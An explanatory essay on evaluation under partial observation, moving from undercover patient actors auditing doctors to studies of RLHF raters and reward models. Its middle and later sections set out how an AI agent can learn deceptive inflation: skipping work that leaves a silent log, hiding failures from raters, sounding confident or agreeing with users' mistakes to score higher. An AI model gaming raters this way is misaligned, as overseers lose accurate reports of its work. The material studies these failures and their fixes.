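The researchers gave doctors an opportunity for error at every visit, so these percentages do not measure how often doctors make such errors in everyday practice. Weiner has put the rate of contextual errors in real medical visits at about 15%.

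### The cost of errors that charts conceal

Schwartz, Weiner and colleagues (2012), in *Uncharted territory*, estimated what the errors in these 399 visits cost. They compared each doctor's orders with the right plan for that version of the case. They added up the price of every unnecessary test or treatment and every necessary one the doctor omitted, mostly at the rates paid by Medicare, the US public insurance programme. The total was about $174,000, of which only $8,745 (5%) could be detected from the charts alone.

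The 5% comes from the design of the cases, not from a trial of auditors searching charts for errors. In the simple version, the obvious diagnosis was correct, so a reader could see from the chart whether the treatment matched it. In the other versions, a doctor who missed the complication recorded the obvious diagnosis and treated that. Schwartz and colleagues therefore counted errors in the simple version as visible and all others as hidden. A sharp auditor might have found a few of the hidden errors, and a study with more simple visits would have produced a higher percentage.

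The dollar total also depends on the assumption that an omitted treatment would have been worth at least its price. If a doctor prescribed more of the inhaler that the asthma patient couldn't afford, the researchers assumed the patient wouldn't buy it and counted the prescription as costing nothing. They counted the missed chance to give him a generic inhaler as a loss of $163.79, the price of a month's supply. They ignored anything that happened after 30 days, so the total leaves out most of the later harm.

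A minority of visits accounted for much of the cost. The average was $436 per visit, but the median cost of a faulty plan ranged from $30 to $231, depending on the version. In one expensive case, an older man was losing weight because he couldn't get enough to eat. According to Weiner, more than half of the doctors thought of cancer and ordered tests such as a colonoscopy and a CT scan, although the man needed meals. This case tests restraint as well as attentiveness, because unexplained weight loss tempts doctors to order cancer tests.

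Schwartz and Weiner own a company that offers assessments by undercover actors, so they have an interest in showing that charts miss a lot. They declared this in the paper and said they had not yet received any payments.

### Scoring every sentence of the conversation

If charts leave out too much, an evaluator could score the whole conversation instead. Researchers have done this since 1977 with the Roter Interaction Analysis System. According to *Modifications to the Roter Interaction Analysis System (RIAS) coding scheme*, coders assign each utterance in a visit to one of 40 categories. Researchers can then combine the category counts into a score for how patient-centred the conversation was.

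Weiner's team applied the Roter system to the 399 actor visits and tested whether its scores could distinguish visits in which the doctor's plan dealt with the patient's actual problem from visits in which it did not. None could, including two summary scores for patient-centredness.

Weiner, Schwartz and colleagues (2013) explain how this can happen in *Patient-Centered Decision Making and Health Care Outcomes*. Suppose a patient with high blood pressure mentions losing his job, and the doctor says she is sorry and remarks on the rough economy. The Roter system codes her reply as patient-centred. But if she doesn't realise that he can no longer afford his tablets, his blood pressure will stay high. Binns-Calvey met doctors who held her hand, said they were sorry about her son and still recommended the operation.

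The comparison covered only four cases, and the team had developed a rival way of scoring conversations. The comparison also did not test whether sympathy is good for patients in other ways. Still, the Roter coders had the full conversation, which contains far more than a chart, and their scores did not correspond to how individualised the care was. They classified the doctor's sentences by type, and a sympathetic sentence counts as the same type whether or not the doctor has understood the problem.

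### Real patients with hidden recorders

The 2013 study's main purpose was to test whether individualised care improved patients' health. At two clinics for US military veterans, 774 patients carried hidden recorders into visits with 139 doctors in specialist training, who had agreed to take part. The researchers found 548 clues in 403 of the visits. For 208 of these clues, the patient revealed a relevant difficulty, either unprompted or when the doctor asked. The doctors adapted the care plan to 123 of these difficulties (59%).

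For each clue, the researchers decided in advance what would count as a good outcome, such as any fall in blood pressure or keeping the next appointment. A coder who didn't know how the doctor had responded then checked the patient's records from the next nine months for that outcome. Results were available for 157 difficulties. The outcome was good in 68 of the 96 cases with an adapted plan (71%) and in 28 of the 61 without one (46%).

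Nobody assigned the plans at random, so doctors may have adapted plans more often when the problem was easy to solve. The two groups also had different mixes of problems. For example, patients who had refused a vaccine or a colonoscopy seldom changed their minds under either kind of plan, and they made up 13 of the 61 cases without an adapted plan but only 8 of the 96 with one. A rough correction based on the published counts gives the cases without an adapted plan the same mix of clues as the others. About 57% of them would then have had a good outcome, which reduces the gap from 25 points to 14.

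The benefit also varied by type of clue, although the numbers are small. Among patients who had been missing appointments, 11 of 13 with an adapted plan kept their next one, compared with 4 of 11 without. Blood pressure fell in all 17 patients whose clue was their blood pressure, whether or not their plan was adapted. Weiner reports that a later study of 4,496 recordings at six veterans' clinics had similar results.

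### Knowing what there was to notice

The doctors in the 2013 study asked about only 177 of the 548 clues. If a doctor didn't ask and the patient didn't volunteer anything, the researchers couldn't know whether the clue pointed to a real difficulty. They left these cases out of the analysis, so the method misses some of the worst inattention.

When the patient is an actor, the researchers know what the doctor should find out because they wrote the case. Each case is a planted situation, in which attentive and inattentive behaviour produce different records. A chart that prescribes a generic inhaler and one that prescribes a higher dose both look reasonable to an outsider, but someone who knows that this patient can't afford his inhaler can tell which doctor found out. Planting complications also makes them common enough to measure, as it did for the checking agent in the example with invented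 numbers.

It also matters that the actors come unannounced. In experiments Weiner describes, medical students and junior doctors trained to follow up clues about patients' lives did better than untrained colleagues in a simulation laboratory, where they knew they were being observed. But when the trained doctors saw real patients who carried hidden recorders, they did no better than the untrained ones.

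Telling clinicians their results can change what they do, but may not change their attention to clues. In *Impact of Unannounced Standardized Patient Audit and Feedback on Care* (2020), Schwartz, Peskin and colleagues sent actors on 217 visits to 59 doctors and nurse practitioners in New Jersey. After the first two visits, each clinician received a report and a coaching call. Clinicians then carried out 56% of expected actions, up from 46%, though the study had no comparison group for this measure.

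Much of the gain came from tasks that a clinician can turn into a routine. The rate of giving proper guidance on quitting smoking rose from 24% to 58%, and the rate of identifying depression rose from 52% to 70%. The rate of finding out why a patient with diabetes was not taking the medicine hardly changed (59% to 60%), and the rate of noticing a patient's reluctance to have cancer screening went from 39% to 34%, which could be due to chance. Feedback based on recordings of real patients may work better for this kind of attention. Weiner reports that in one group of doctors, the rate of adapting care to patients' lives rose from 54% to 88%, though he adds that it usually levels off at 70–80%.

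### Limits and costs

Four cases with one personal hint each cover little of what a doctor might need to notice. Weiner lists 12 areas of life that can affect treatment, from money to spiritual beliefs, and a doctor who misses a remark about a job may be quick to notice grief. With at most four visits per doctor, the 2010 study is much better evidence about the doctors as a group than about any one doctor. Actors also normally come as new patients, so they can't test what a doctor notices about someone she has treated for years.

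Case writers must decide what the right plan is. That is easy when the patient can't afford an inhaler but harder for the hip operation, which might still be a good idea if someone else could look after the son. Actors can also depart from the script. Binns-Calvey was supposed to mention the son only once. She admits she "almost cheated" with one doctor by returning to the difficulty of her decision at the end of the visit, because she liked him and wanted him to get the clue. He still missed it, though he noticed the signs of a thyroid problem.

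Asking doctors for consent can skew the sample, because those who refuse may differ from those who agree. In *Quality of care for tuberculosis and HIV in the private health sector*, a South African study, only 221 of 385 eligible general practitioners (57%) agreed to receive actors. *Tuberculosis care quality in urban Nigeria* avoided this problem by obtaining permission to send actors without the clinicians' consent, which involves a greater deception. *The effect of a mystery shopper scheme on prescribing behavior* defends deceiving doctors if researchers keep the doctors' identities confidential, expose them to minimal risk and could learn something valuable.

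The work is also slow. Zabar, Hanley and colleagues (2014), in *Unannounced standardized patients*, paid actors $25 an hour for visits to a New York clinic and gave each one seven hours of training before a practice visit. The hardest part of scheduling was finding available actors. In New Jersey, each practice needed a staff member who knew about the project to book the actors in and keep their visits out of the billing records. The 217 visits took almost two years.

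Doctors can also learn about the actors from colleagues. Doctors in the chart studies rarely recognised the actors, but 22% of the junior doctors in New York reported detecting one, mostly after the visit and often through conversations with colleagues. Those who detected an actor scored no differently from those who didn't. But a doctor who hears about a case before meeting the actor knows what to look for, so researchers need to write new cases if they want to keep testing the same doctors.

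## A mathematical model of an evaluator who sees only part of the work

An auditor who reads a chart with no entry about smoking has to guess whether the doctor skipped the subject or discussed it without writing it down. Any score she gives the doctor depends partly on that guess. In *When Your AIs Deceive You*, Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) work out what RLHF does to an AI agent when human raters have to guess in this way. The raters see only part of what happened, which is called partial observability.

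### What happened and what the rater believes

In one of the paper's examples, an agent installs the programming language Python on a user's computer and may then add NumPy, a Python library for numerical work. What actually happens, s, is the full sequence of states the computer goes through. Both installations might succeed, for example, or the agent might install Python and stop.

The rater sees an observation, o, rather than s. Here, o is the log of messages from the run. A successful NumPy installation prints nothing by default, so both courses of events leave the same log, which contains a single message confirming that Python is installed.

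The rater then forms a belief B about what happened, where B(s | o) is the probability she gives to s after seeing o. A rater who sees only the Python message might think it 50% likely that the agent also installed NumPy and 50% likely that it never tried.

The true return, G(s), is the value to the rater of what actually happened. The return she infers, G_obs(s), is the average value of everything she thinks may have happened, weighted by her belief:

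G_obs(s) = Σ B(s′ | o) × G(s′)

Here o is the observation that s produces, and the sum covers every possible course of events s′. If adding NumPy is worth 5 and stopping is worth 0, the rater in the example infers a return of 2.5, whichever the agent did.

In training, the rater compares pairs of logs. She prefers the first with probability σ(β × d), where d is the difference between the two inferred returns and β measures how consistently she picks the log she thinks is better. Standard RLHF treats her choices as evidence about G, as if she had seen everything. With unlimited comparisons, it instead recovers G_obs, apart from a constant that doesn't affect which behaviour scores highest. It then selects the policy with the highest average inferred return, J_obs, but that policy may not have the highest average true return, J.

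### Two ways to look better

A run's overestimation error is the amount by which G_obs exceeds G, and its underestimation error is the amount by which G exceeds G_obs. Each is zero if there is no such excess. In the example, the rater underestimates the agent that installed NumPy by 2.5 and overestimates the agent that stopped, also by 2.5.

Lang and colleagues average these errors over all of a policy's runs and compare the policy with the best one, meaning the one with the highest J. They define two failures:

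- Deceptive inflation: the policy has a higher average overestimation error than the best policy, and a higher J_obs.
- Overjustification: the policy has a lower average underestimation error than the best policy, and a lower J.

In AXRP's podcast interview *RLHF Problems with Scott Emmons*, Emmons, a co-author of the paper, illustrates deceptive inflation and overjustification with a child told by his parents to clean the house. Sweeping the dirt under the couch is deceptive inflation, while repeatedly carrying his broom through the living room to show his parents he is working is overjustification, because the detour takes longer and they are trying to watch television. Neither definition requires intention. An agent can learn either behaviour by trial and error, without any idea of what the rater believes.

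The main theorem assumes that a given course of events always produces the same observation. If RLHF selects a policy that is not the best, and the best policy does not have the highest J_obs, then the selected policy must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both.

The proof uses the fact that, in any run, the overestimation error minus the underestimation error equals G_obs − G. Averaged over a policy's runs, this difference is J_obs − J. The selected policy has a higher J_obs and a lower J than the best policy, so its J_obs − J is larger. Its average overestimation error must therefore be higher, or its average underestimation error lower. A higher overestimation error together with the higher J_obs is deceptive inflation, and a lower underestimation error together with the lower J is overjustification.

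The theorem does not imply that RLHF must go wrong, or that the loss is large when it does. But it relies on few details of RLHF, and Emmons thinks the same tension arises in any process that maximises how good people believe the result to be.

### How a quiet success loses

Suppose the NumPy installation always succeeds. The agent can install NumPy quietly or turn on verbose logging, which proves that the installation worked but fills the log with text the rater doesn't want. If the quiet run is worth 5 to her and the clutter reduces that by 1, the verbose run is worth 4.

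The verbose log leaves the rater in no doubt about what the agent did, so she infers a return of 4. She infers only 2.5 from the quiet log, because she thinks the agent may have done nothing. With β = 1, she prefers the verbose log 82% of the time, and RLHF trains the agent to produce it. The underestimation error falls from 2.5 to 0 and the true return falls from 5 to 4, which meets both conditions for overjustification.

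The less the rater trusts a quiet log, the more of the job's value to her the agent will give up to prove it did the work. At 50% trust, verbose logging scores higher as long as it reduces that value by less than 2.5, half of the total. Above 80% trust, a quiet log scores higher than a verbose one that reduces the value by 1. But an agent that installs nothing also leaves a quiet log, so it scores as well as one that does the work quietly.

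Real installations sometimes fail. In Lang and colleagues' version, a failed attempt prints an error message and lowers the return by 1. The table shows each policy's average return if half of all attempts fail. The returns exclude Python, which the agent installs in every case. Trust is the rater's probability that a silent log means a successful installation.

| Policy | True return | Inferred return at 10% trust | Inferred return at 90% trust |
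|---|---|---|---|
| Install NumPy quietly | 2.0 | −0.25 | 1.75 |
| Install NumPy with verbose logging | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Skip NumPy | 0 | 0.5 | 4.5 |

The quiet installation is best for the rater, but RLHF doesn't select it at any level of trust. Below 30% trust, the agent installs with verbose logging. Above 30%, it skips the installation, because skipping always produces the silent log, whereas a quiet attempt sometimes ends in a visible error. Similarly, if the record doesn't list a check that found no problem, the evaluator can't distinguish it from a skipped check.

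Choosing between logs differently would not necessarily help. Lang and colleagues construct a simpler case in which the best action and a worse one can look identical, but the worse one produces the better-looking observation more reliably. In that case, no rule for choosing between observations leads standard RLHF to the best action.

The researchers also ran small simulations, in which a program learned rewards from a simulated rater's choices and then computed the best policy for those rewards. The program chose verbose logging at 10% trust and skipped NumPy at 90% trust. These results confirm the algebra, but the simulations involved no language model or human raters.

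Skipping NumPy at 90% trust is deceptive inflation, since the rater overestimates the agent by 4.5. An agent can also inflate its score by keeping failures out of the record. In an example where a failure lowers the reward by 5 and hiding it lowers it by another 1, RLHF trains the agent to hide failures unless the rater thinks there is more than an 83% chance that a log showing no failure conceals one. Emergency doctors who recorded examinations they apparently hadn't done were doing something similar to inflation, whereas a nurse who left a patient's bedside to document her care more fully would be overjustifying.

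Emmons describes overjustification as a tax on people's caution about what an AI is doing. He and the podcast's host, Daniel Filan, compare it with costly signalling in economics, where someone proves a good quality by doing something hard, as a job applicant might by earning a difficult degree. In RLHF, the rater bears the cost of the signal and the agent gets the higher score. Filan points out that a developer worried about misbehaviour might welcome an agent that takes care to show its work. The calculation above treats the verbose log as useless. If the developer would learn something from it, the true cost is below 1 and there may be no cost at all.

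### Correcting for the rater's beliefs

Lang and colleagues propose fixing the problem by changing how the training system interprets the rater's choices, without changing what she sees. Emmons gives the simple example of a rater whose screen swaps red and blue. If she seems to prefer blue, a system that knows about the swap can conclude that she prefers red.

The same idea works for NumPy. At 10% trust, the rater's choices show that she values the silent log at 0.5. A system given her beliefs can treat that value as an average, weighted 10% on quiet success and 90% on skipping. It can infer that skipping is worth 0 from logs she interprets without doubt, because a return is a sum of rewards for individual states and the same states recur in different runs. A quiet success is therefore worth 0.5 ÷ 0.1 = 5. In the simulations, the corrected system installed NumPy quietly at both 10% and 90%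 trust. At 10%, the rater still underestimated the agent's work by 2.25 on average, but the agent no longer lost credit as a result.

The system can recover the true return only if the feedback contains enough information. Each observation gives the system one equation for the average of the returns the rater thinks possible, weighted by the rater's beliefs. Two sets of returns produce identical feedback if, apart from a constant, the difference between them averages to zero under those beliefs for every observation. The system can rule out any difference that no assignment of rewards to states could produce. Lang and colleagues call the remaining differences the ambiguity, and they prove that feedback determines the true return, up to a constant, exactly when the ambiguity contains only zero. In their notation, the condition is ker B ∩ im Γ = {0}, where B is the matrix of beliefs and Γ converts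 rewards for states into returns for whole runs.

Emmons explains the condition in terms of proportions. Suppose a rater can see whether the agent tried to install something but not whether it succeeded. She might think there is a 10% chance of failure when it tried and none when it didn't. Her feedback then weights the outcomes differently in the two cases, so the system can work out the value of each. If she always assigns two outcomes probabilities in the same ratio, no amount of feedback can separate their values.

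In the example with hidden failures, a successful installation produces the same log whether or not the agent had arranged to hide errors, so the rater's choices reveal only the average value of the two kinds of success. She values both kinds equally, but the system can't rule out that she puts a huge value on successes where the agent had arranged to hide errors. If it infers that she does, the agent learns to make that arrangement. In one of the two simulations of this example, the corrected agent still hid failures. In the other, it chose the best policy, which Lang and colleagues attribute to luck.

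The correction can even lead to a worse choice. Suppose two actions look identical and are equally good, and a third is visibly better. Standard RLHF correctly picks the third. With the correction, the feedback reveals only the average value of the first two, so the system may give one of them a huge value and the other a very low one, and then choose the one it overvalued. Lang and colleagues see a need for learning methods that find safe answers among all those consistent with the feedback, or that act cautiously when they can't find one.

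### How realistic the assumptions are

The repair requires the system to know the rater's beliefs. Lang and colleagues prove that small errors about those beliefs cause only small errors in the inferred return, provided there is no ambiguity. But a small error in the inferred return can still change the agent's behaviour. If the system in the NumPy example assumes 20% trust when the true figure is 10%, it values a quiet success at 0.5 ÷ 0.2 = 2.5. A verbose success is worth 4, so the agent goes back to verbose logging. Any assumed figure above 12.5% has this effect.

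It is also unrealistic to assume that people assign a probability to every possible sequence of events. In *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, Lang and Forré (2025) suggest modelling people's beliefs about a run's features instead. They cite an early experiment in which raters watching a video thought a simulated robot hand had grasped a ball when the hand was only in front of the ball. A system that accounted for this mistake could credit grasping rather than hovering.

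Nobody has a full list of the features a rater uses, so Lang and Forré relax the requirement further. A substitute model is good enough if it can represent every set of values and every pattern of feedback that the rater's real way of thinking allows, and if it leaves no ambiguity. They propose building one from a large pretrained AI model. The work is theoretical, and they leave testing the proposal to future research.

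The rater in these models is unusually rational. She averages correctly over her beliefs, and how often she chooses one log over another shows exactly how much she prefers it. Emmons calls this a generous assumption. It strengthens the case that RLHF can fail, because the failures occur even with such a rater. However, the case for the repair is weaker because the repair relies on reading precise values from her choices.

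Better judgement about individual logs would not remove the problem. If the rater knew the agent's exact policy and reasoned perfectly, J_obs would equal J, because her average estimate would be right for every policy. But she would have to revise her beliefs whenever training changed the agent. Filan describes how a rater who thinks deception is 80% likely gets an agent that overjustifies, while one who thinks it is 1% likely gets an agent that deceives, so neither rater's belief matches the agent she gets.

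Lang and colleagues also assume a fixed observation channel, in which what the rater sees depends on the state of the environment and not directly on the agent's actions. This excludes, for example, an AI that manages someone's assets and falsely assures the owner that they are growing. The omission matters a lot for chatbots and agents, which write much of their own record. A developer can also change the channel, for example by asking for feedback after the outcome is known. Lang and colleagues mention combining a few expensive ratings based on full observation with many cheap ones based on partial observation. Emmons suggests tools that let raters investigate what an agent did, though these would take money to build and time to use.

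Finally, their agent sees the full state of the environment without effort. The model can therefore show why an agent would conceal or advertise what it did, but not why it would fail to notice something. Explaining that would require a model in which the agent's attention is limited.

### Paying for the measured part of a job

In Holmström and Milgrom's *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses* (1991), a worker divides limited attention between tasks, and the employer can measure only some of them. In one example, a teacher covers both basic skills, which tests measure, and higher-order thinking, which they don't. The school pays a fixed wage plus a bonus for each unit of measured performance.

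Let v₁ be the value to the school of a little more effort on basic skills and v₂ the value of a little more on thinking. Let k be the effort the teacher withdraws from thinking for each extra unit on basic skills. For a teacher who doesn't mind risk, the best bonus rate is:

v₁ − k × v₂

If v₁ is 3, v₂ is 2 and k is 0.5, the best bonus is 2, less than the full value of the measured work. If k is 1.5, the best bonus is zero. At higher values of k, the school would ideally penalise good test results. If k is negative, work on basic skills makes it easier to teach thinking, and the best bonus is higher than v₁ because it encourages both kinds of work. If the teacher dislikes risk and the tests are noisy, the best bonus moves closer to zero.

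Holmström and Milgrom prove a stronger result about a contractor who remodels a home. The customer can measure whether the work finishes on time, but not courtesy, attention to detail or helpful advice. If the contractor's burden depends only on total effort, and the job is worthless without some of the unmeasured work, the customer does best to pay a fixed price with no bonus for punctuality, even when the contractor doesn't mind risk. Any bonus, however small, would lead the contractor to put all the effort into punctuality, because an hour spent on it would pay more than an hour spent on anything else.

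Care can also disappear without any misunderstanding. The customer knows that a bonus would draw effort away from the details, and nobody deceives her or advertises anything. Measuring punctuality more accurately would not help. In this model, the remedies are to weaken the incentive, restrict competing activities or divide the work differently. For example, a factory can give machine maintenance to someone other than the worker who earns a bonus for output.

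### From workers to trained models

Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, apply this economic model to AI. They assume that an agent divides limited resources, such as computation, among several dimensions of quality, and that its behaviour reflects partly the evaluator's scores and partly the developer's real goals. Only the real goals give weight to dimensions that the evaluator doesn't measure, so the agent puts less effort into them than the developer would want.

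Suppose two dimensions of the work are equally valuable, the evaluator measures only one of them, at its true value, and scores and real goals influence the agent equally. The agent then gives the measured dimension a weight of 1 and the other a weight of 0.5. If quality rises with the square root of effort, the agent puts 80% of its effort into the measured dimension and 20% into the other, although an equal split would be best.

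Wang and Huang's conclusion that this distortion is inevitable depends on their assumption that effort on one dimension never improves another. Holmström and Milgrom's formula allows for tasks that support each other. An agent that rereads a contract may catch both errors the grader would see and errors it wouldn't, so a strong reward for visible accuracy could also encourage care that the grader doesn't measure.

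The comparison with workers also fails on motivation. The contractor does good work for a fixed price because Holmström and Milgrom assume that people will do a certain amount of work without a bonus and will divide it as the customer asks. Reinforcement learning has no equivalent of a wage that makes people willing to do this. A language model does start with habits from earlier training, and weak rewards may leave those habits largely intact, but weak rewards can't make a model careful if it wasn't already.

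Removing the reward also affects a worker and a trained agent differently. In the economic model, the worker's preferences stay the same, so the worker returns to the neglected task when the employer drops the bonus. Training changes the agent's policy, so a developer who stops rewarding the measured task still has the agent that the reward produced. An agent may also be able to do both tasks if it is allowed to run longer, so measured work crowds out unmeasured work only if time, computation or a length penalty limits how much the agent does.

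Developers have one advantage over employers because they can inspect a reward model. Wang and Huang propose calculating how strongly its score responds to each dimension of quality and comparing this with how much the developer values that dimension. For example, if the score rises with length but the developer wants concise answers, the developer can predict before deployment that the agent will pad its answers. The score doesn't respond at all to care that leaves no trace in the transcript. The calculation would show the developer that the score does nothing to protect such care, but only if someone had included it in the list of dimensions.

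## What human raters and reward models give credit for

Lang and colleagues model a rater who weighs every possibility correctly before comparing two logs. Many real raters are paid online workers who see two replies and have no quick way to check either. They can judge confidence, length and warmth just by reading, and reward models trained on their choices tend to give credit for the same qualities.

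### How a rater's choice reaches the model

A rater would usually have to look outside the page to verify a claim in either reply. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, expect fluency to influence raters more than accuracy does, because accuracy takes effort to check and earlier work they cite shows that raters look for shortcuts.

Raters can agree about which reply is better without agreeing about what is wrong with it. In *Human vs. artificial intelligence* (2025), a beginner, an advanced evaluator and an expert compared doctors' written advice on medicines with a chatbot's. Each preferred the doctor's reply in at least 97% of the 70 cases. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance, their agreement was 0.94 on which reply they preferred but only 0.49 on which replies contained factual errors. The beginner found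 errors in 4 of the doctors' replies and the expert in 12.

If raters can't detect a quality, they split evenly between a reply that has it and an otherwise equal one that doesn't. The reward model then fits their choices best by giving both replies the same score. If raters mistake some other feature for the quality, the reward model learns to reward that feature.

Training can amplify a small bias in ratings. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) illustrates this with hypothetical figures. Suppose two replies deserve an even split, but in a fifth of ratings some bias raises the chance of choosing the more confident one from 50% to 65%. Raters then choose it 53% of the time overall, and a reward model that fits this exactly scores it 0.12 higher. At the ideal optimum of RLHF, the bias multiplies the odds of producing the confident reply rather than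 the other by exp(0.12 ÷ λ), where λ is the strength of the penalty for moving away from the starting model. If λ is 0.1, the odds more than triple.

Collecting more ratings doesn't remove a bias that most raters share. Developers usually test a reward model by how well it predicts choices left out of its training, but if those choices come from the same raters, learning their bias raises its score.

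Training on flawed scores caused problems before anyone used RLHF on language models. Gehrmann describes how researchers trained translation and summarisation systems on metrics that counted words shared with a reference text. The systems learned to produce clumsy sentences that scored well.

### Confident wording and missed errors

Hosking and colleagues ran two experiments in 2023 with paid raters who were native English speakers. In the first, the raters judged 900 news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides. Four language models had written most of them, and people had written the rest. One group scored each text from 1 to 5 by whatever standard they thought important. Another group checked each text for ten kinds of error. The researchers then estimated how much each kind of error lowered the overall score.

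Refusing a reasonable request lowered the score most. Factual errors and misrepresentations of the source material lowered it much less. Harmful content and bad grammar had no measurable effect, probably because fewer than 1% of the texts contained them.

The raters' overall impression of a reply also seems to have influenced their judgement of its facts. As an attention check, the researchers sometimes showed them a reply to a different request. Raters correctly called these replies irrelevant, but they also marked them as factually wrong more often, even though they had been told to judge facts regardless of the request.

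In the second experiment, Hosking and colleagues told the models either to answer "authoritatively, assertively and persuasively" or to sound cautious and uncertain. The raters, who couldn't see these instructions, judged 1,500 texts. To estimate the true error rates, the researchers checked 300 examples for each kind of error themselves. Raters missed factual errors in general, and they missed more in assertive texts. They thought the cautious texts contained more factual errors than ordinary ones, but the researchers found fewer, perhaps because cautious texts were shorter and made fewer claims. These comparisons leave out refusals, which the cautious instruction made much more common.

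Assertive wording increased what Lang and colleagues call the raters' overestimation of the texts. Assertiveness also correlated with higher overall scores (0.68), though this may be because raters perceive good texts as more assertive. Llama 2 13B, a model trained with RLHF, sounded more assertive than the other models at the same level of rated quality. Hosking and colleagues treat this as only preliminary evidence that RLHF increases assertiveness, because the models also differed in other ways. Command 52B was rated well with less assertive wording, so a model doesn't have to sound certain to score well.

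Long answers can have a similar advantage. In a 2023 analysis by Kabir and colleagues, cited by Hosking and colleagues, 52% of ChatGPT's answers to programming questions contained errors, but people still preferred ChatGPT's answers to human ones 39% of the time. Kabir and colleagues attribute this partly to ChatGPT's wordy, chatty style.

### Five reward models in 2026

*One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) looked for the same biases in five reward models. Four were recent and among the best available, and the fifth was an older model, DeBERTa.

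A test for length bias used school mathematics problems with three answers each: a short correct one and a short incorrect one, both averaging under 200 words, and a wordy correct one of about 480 words. A reward model without the bias would rank the short and wordy correct answers above the incorrect one equally often. DeBERTa did no better than chance when the correct answer was short, but usually ranked the wordy correct answer above the incorrect one. Several of the newer models had the opposite bias, and sometimes ranked the short incorrect answer above the wordy correct one. Their developers had chosen training data to remove the preference for long answers and seem to have overcorrected.

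To test for overconfidence, Fein and colleagues added "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" to some answers. All five reward models scored wrong answers higher without the phrase. Adding it to correct answers reduced the models' accuracy in ranking them above wrong ones by an average of 22.6%.

In the third test, the user's question included a suggested answer. The test used only questions for which the reward model ranked the correct answer first when there was no suggestion. The table shows how often each model then favoured the suggested answer.

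| Reward model | User suggested a wrong answer | User suggested the right answer |
|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 63% | 60% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 58% | 99.6% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 43% | 84% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 31% | 89% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 24% | 96% |

Even the best of the five favoured the user's mistake in about a quarter of the cases where it could otherwise identify the right answer. Training on such scores would sometimes reward a model for not correcting a mistake.

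Fein and colleagues also tested a fix that needs no retraining. A reward model converts each answer into a long list of numbers, h, and calculates the score from it. The researchers averaged these lists separately for answers that expressed doubt and for the same answers without it. The difference between the two averages, scaled to length 1, is a direction p that represents expressed doubt. Before the model calculated the score, they replaced h with h − (p · h)p, which removes the part of h along p.

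This reduced the penalty for doubt in all five models. Afterwards, they tended to score a direct answer higher on questions they could answer correctly, and an answer that expressed doubt higher on questions they couldn't. The method also reduced length bias and, in three models, a bias towards answers in certain positions in a list. Average accuracy on a general test of reward models fell by at most 0.8 percentage points, from 70.1% to 69.3%.

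The repair did not work for agreement with the user, because removing that direction also reduced agreement with users who were right, or caused other problems. This is unsurprising, since a user's correct suggestion is useful evidence about the answer. Fein and colleagues also found that all five models scored text somewhat higher or lower when it resembled the style of particular language models, and they expect this to be hard to fix with a simple repair too.

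The length repair slightly raised accuracy on mathematics problems, from 62.1% to 62.8%, when the task was to pick the best of 64 ready-made answers. No language model was trained on the repaired scores, so how much the repair would change a chatbot's behaviour is unknown. Most of the tests also used questions with known answers, which makes them weaker evidence about personal advice.

### OpenAI's search for its reward models' criteria

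Fein and colleagues could find only the biases they had thought to test. In *Interpreting Black Box Reward Models* (2026), Sodhi, Li and colleagues at OpenAI tried to describe a reward model's criteria in words without guessing them first. One language model writes a rubric, and another uses it to choose the better reply in each pair. A rubric scores higher the more closely these choices match the reward model's, and reinforcement learning trains the first model to write higher-scoring rubrics.

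They applied this to two reward models, one that had learned from people similar to ordinary ChatGPT users and one that had learned from experts who knew OpenAI's policies well. For the ordinary users' reward model, a top-scoring rubric listed relevance and concrete results ahead of accuracy, and described concrete results as "highly valued even if minor inaccuracies". It also described a preference for replies that accept the user's premise and sound confident, a possible penalty for excessive caution, and credit for suggesting unrequested improvements.

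The rubric for the experts' reward model favoured the exact answer requested, with few extras and at most one clarifying question. It penalised invented details and claims of actions the chatbot hadn't taken, such as "email sent". A restrained reply could therefore score higher with one reward model and lower with the other. The two groups had also seen different requests and replies, so their preferences don't fully explain the contrast.

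For the ordinary users, rubrics trained on the reward model's scores reached about 76% accuracy on new pairs, where guessing would reach 50%. Rubrics trained on the users' choices reached only about 64%, probably because those choices are noisier than a reward model's scores. Sodhi and colleagues accept that a single rubric may be too coarse for varied tasks.

In another example, a reward model trained on people's judgements of how web pages look gave the higher score to a page with broken buttons because its layout was better. A rater could not have found the fault without clicking the buttons.

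### Empathy in written replies

Empathy is a useful test of how people rate care, because a reply can express it whether or not the writer has understood the person. Ayers, Poliak and colleagues (2023), in *Comparing Physician and Artificial Intelligence Chatbot Responses to Patient Questions*, took 195 questions from a public forum where doctors volunteer answers and had ChatGPT answer them too. Clinicians rated both sets of replies without knowing which was which. They judged 45.1% of the chatbot's replies empathetic, compared with 4.6% of the doctors', and preferred the chatbot's reply in 78.6% of evaluations, according to the review *Impact of Large Language Model–Based AI Tools on Physician-Patient Communication* (2026).

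Many later studies had similar results. *AI chatbots versus human healthcare professionals* (Howcroft, Bennett-Weston and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 15 comparisons of empathy from 2023 and 2024, and the AI scored higher in 13. The pooled difference implies about a 73% chance that a chatbot's reply would seem more empathetic than a health professional's. But the results varied widely, and the human replies scored higher in both dermatology studies.

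More recent results are mixed. In *Application of AI Chatbot in Responding to Asynchronous Text-Based Messages From Patients* (2025), a patient panel gave doctors and a chatbot the same median empathy score for messages that explained cancer care, though the doctors' scores were slightly higher overall. For messages about treatment decisions, 49% of ratings of the chatbot's replies were "slightly trustworthy" or worse, compared with 7% for the doctors' replies. In *Physician-revised AI-generated drafts are associated with higher ratings of written explanations* (2026), 30 healthcare professionals judged texts about end-of-life care. About 43% of empathy ratings for doctors' texts and 42% for AI texts were at least 4 out of 5, compared with 85% for AI drafts that a doctor had revised.

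Ruben, Blanch-Hartigan and Hall (2025), in *What is Artificial Intelligence (AI) “Empathy”?*, investigated what readers were responding to. They took 65 question pairs from the 2023 study and showed each of 1,454 people one question and one reply. The readers imagined they had asked the question. The researchers also varied who the readers thought had written the reply. The table gives average empathy ratings out of 5.

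| Actual author | Readers told a doctor wrote it | Readers told a chatbot wrote it |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot | 3.65 | 3.30 |
| Doctor | 2.58 | 2.33 |

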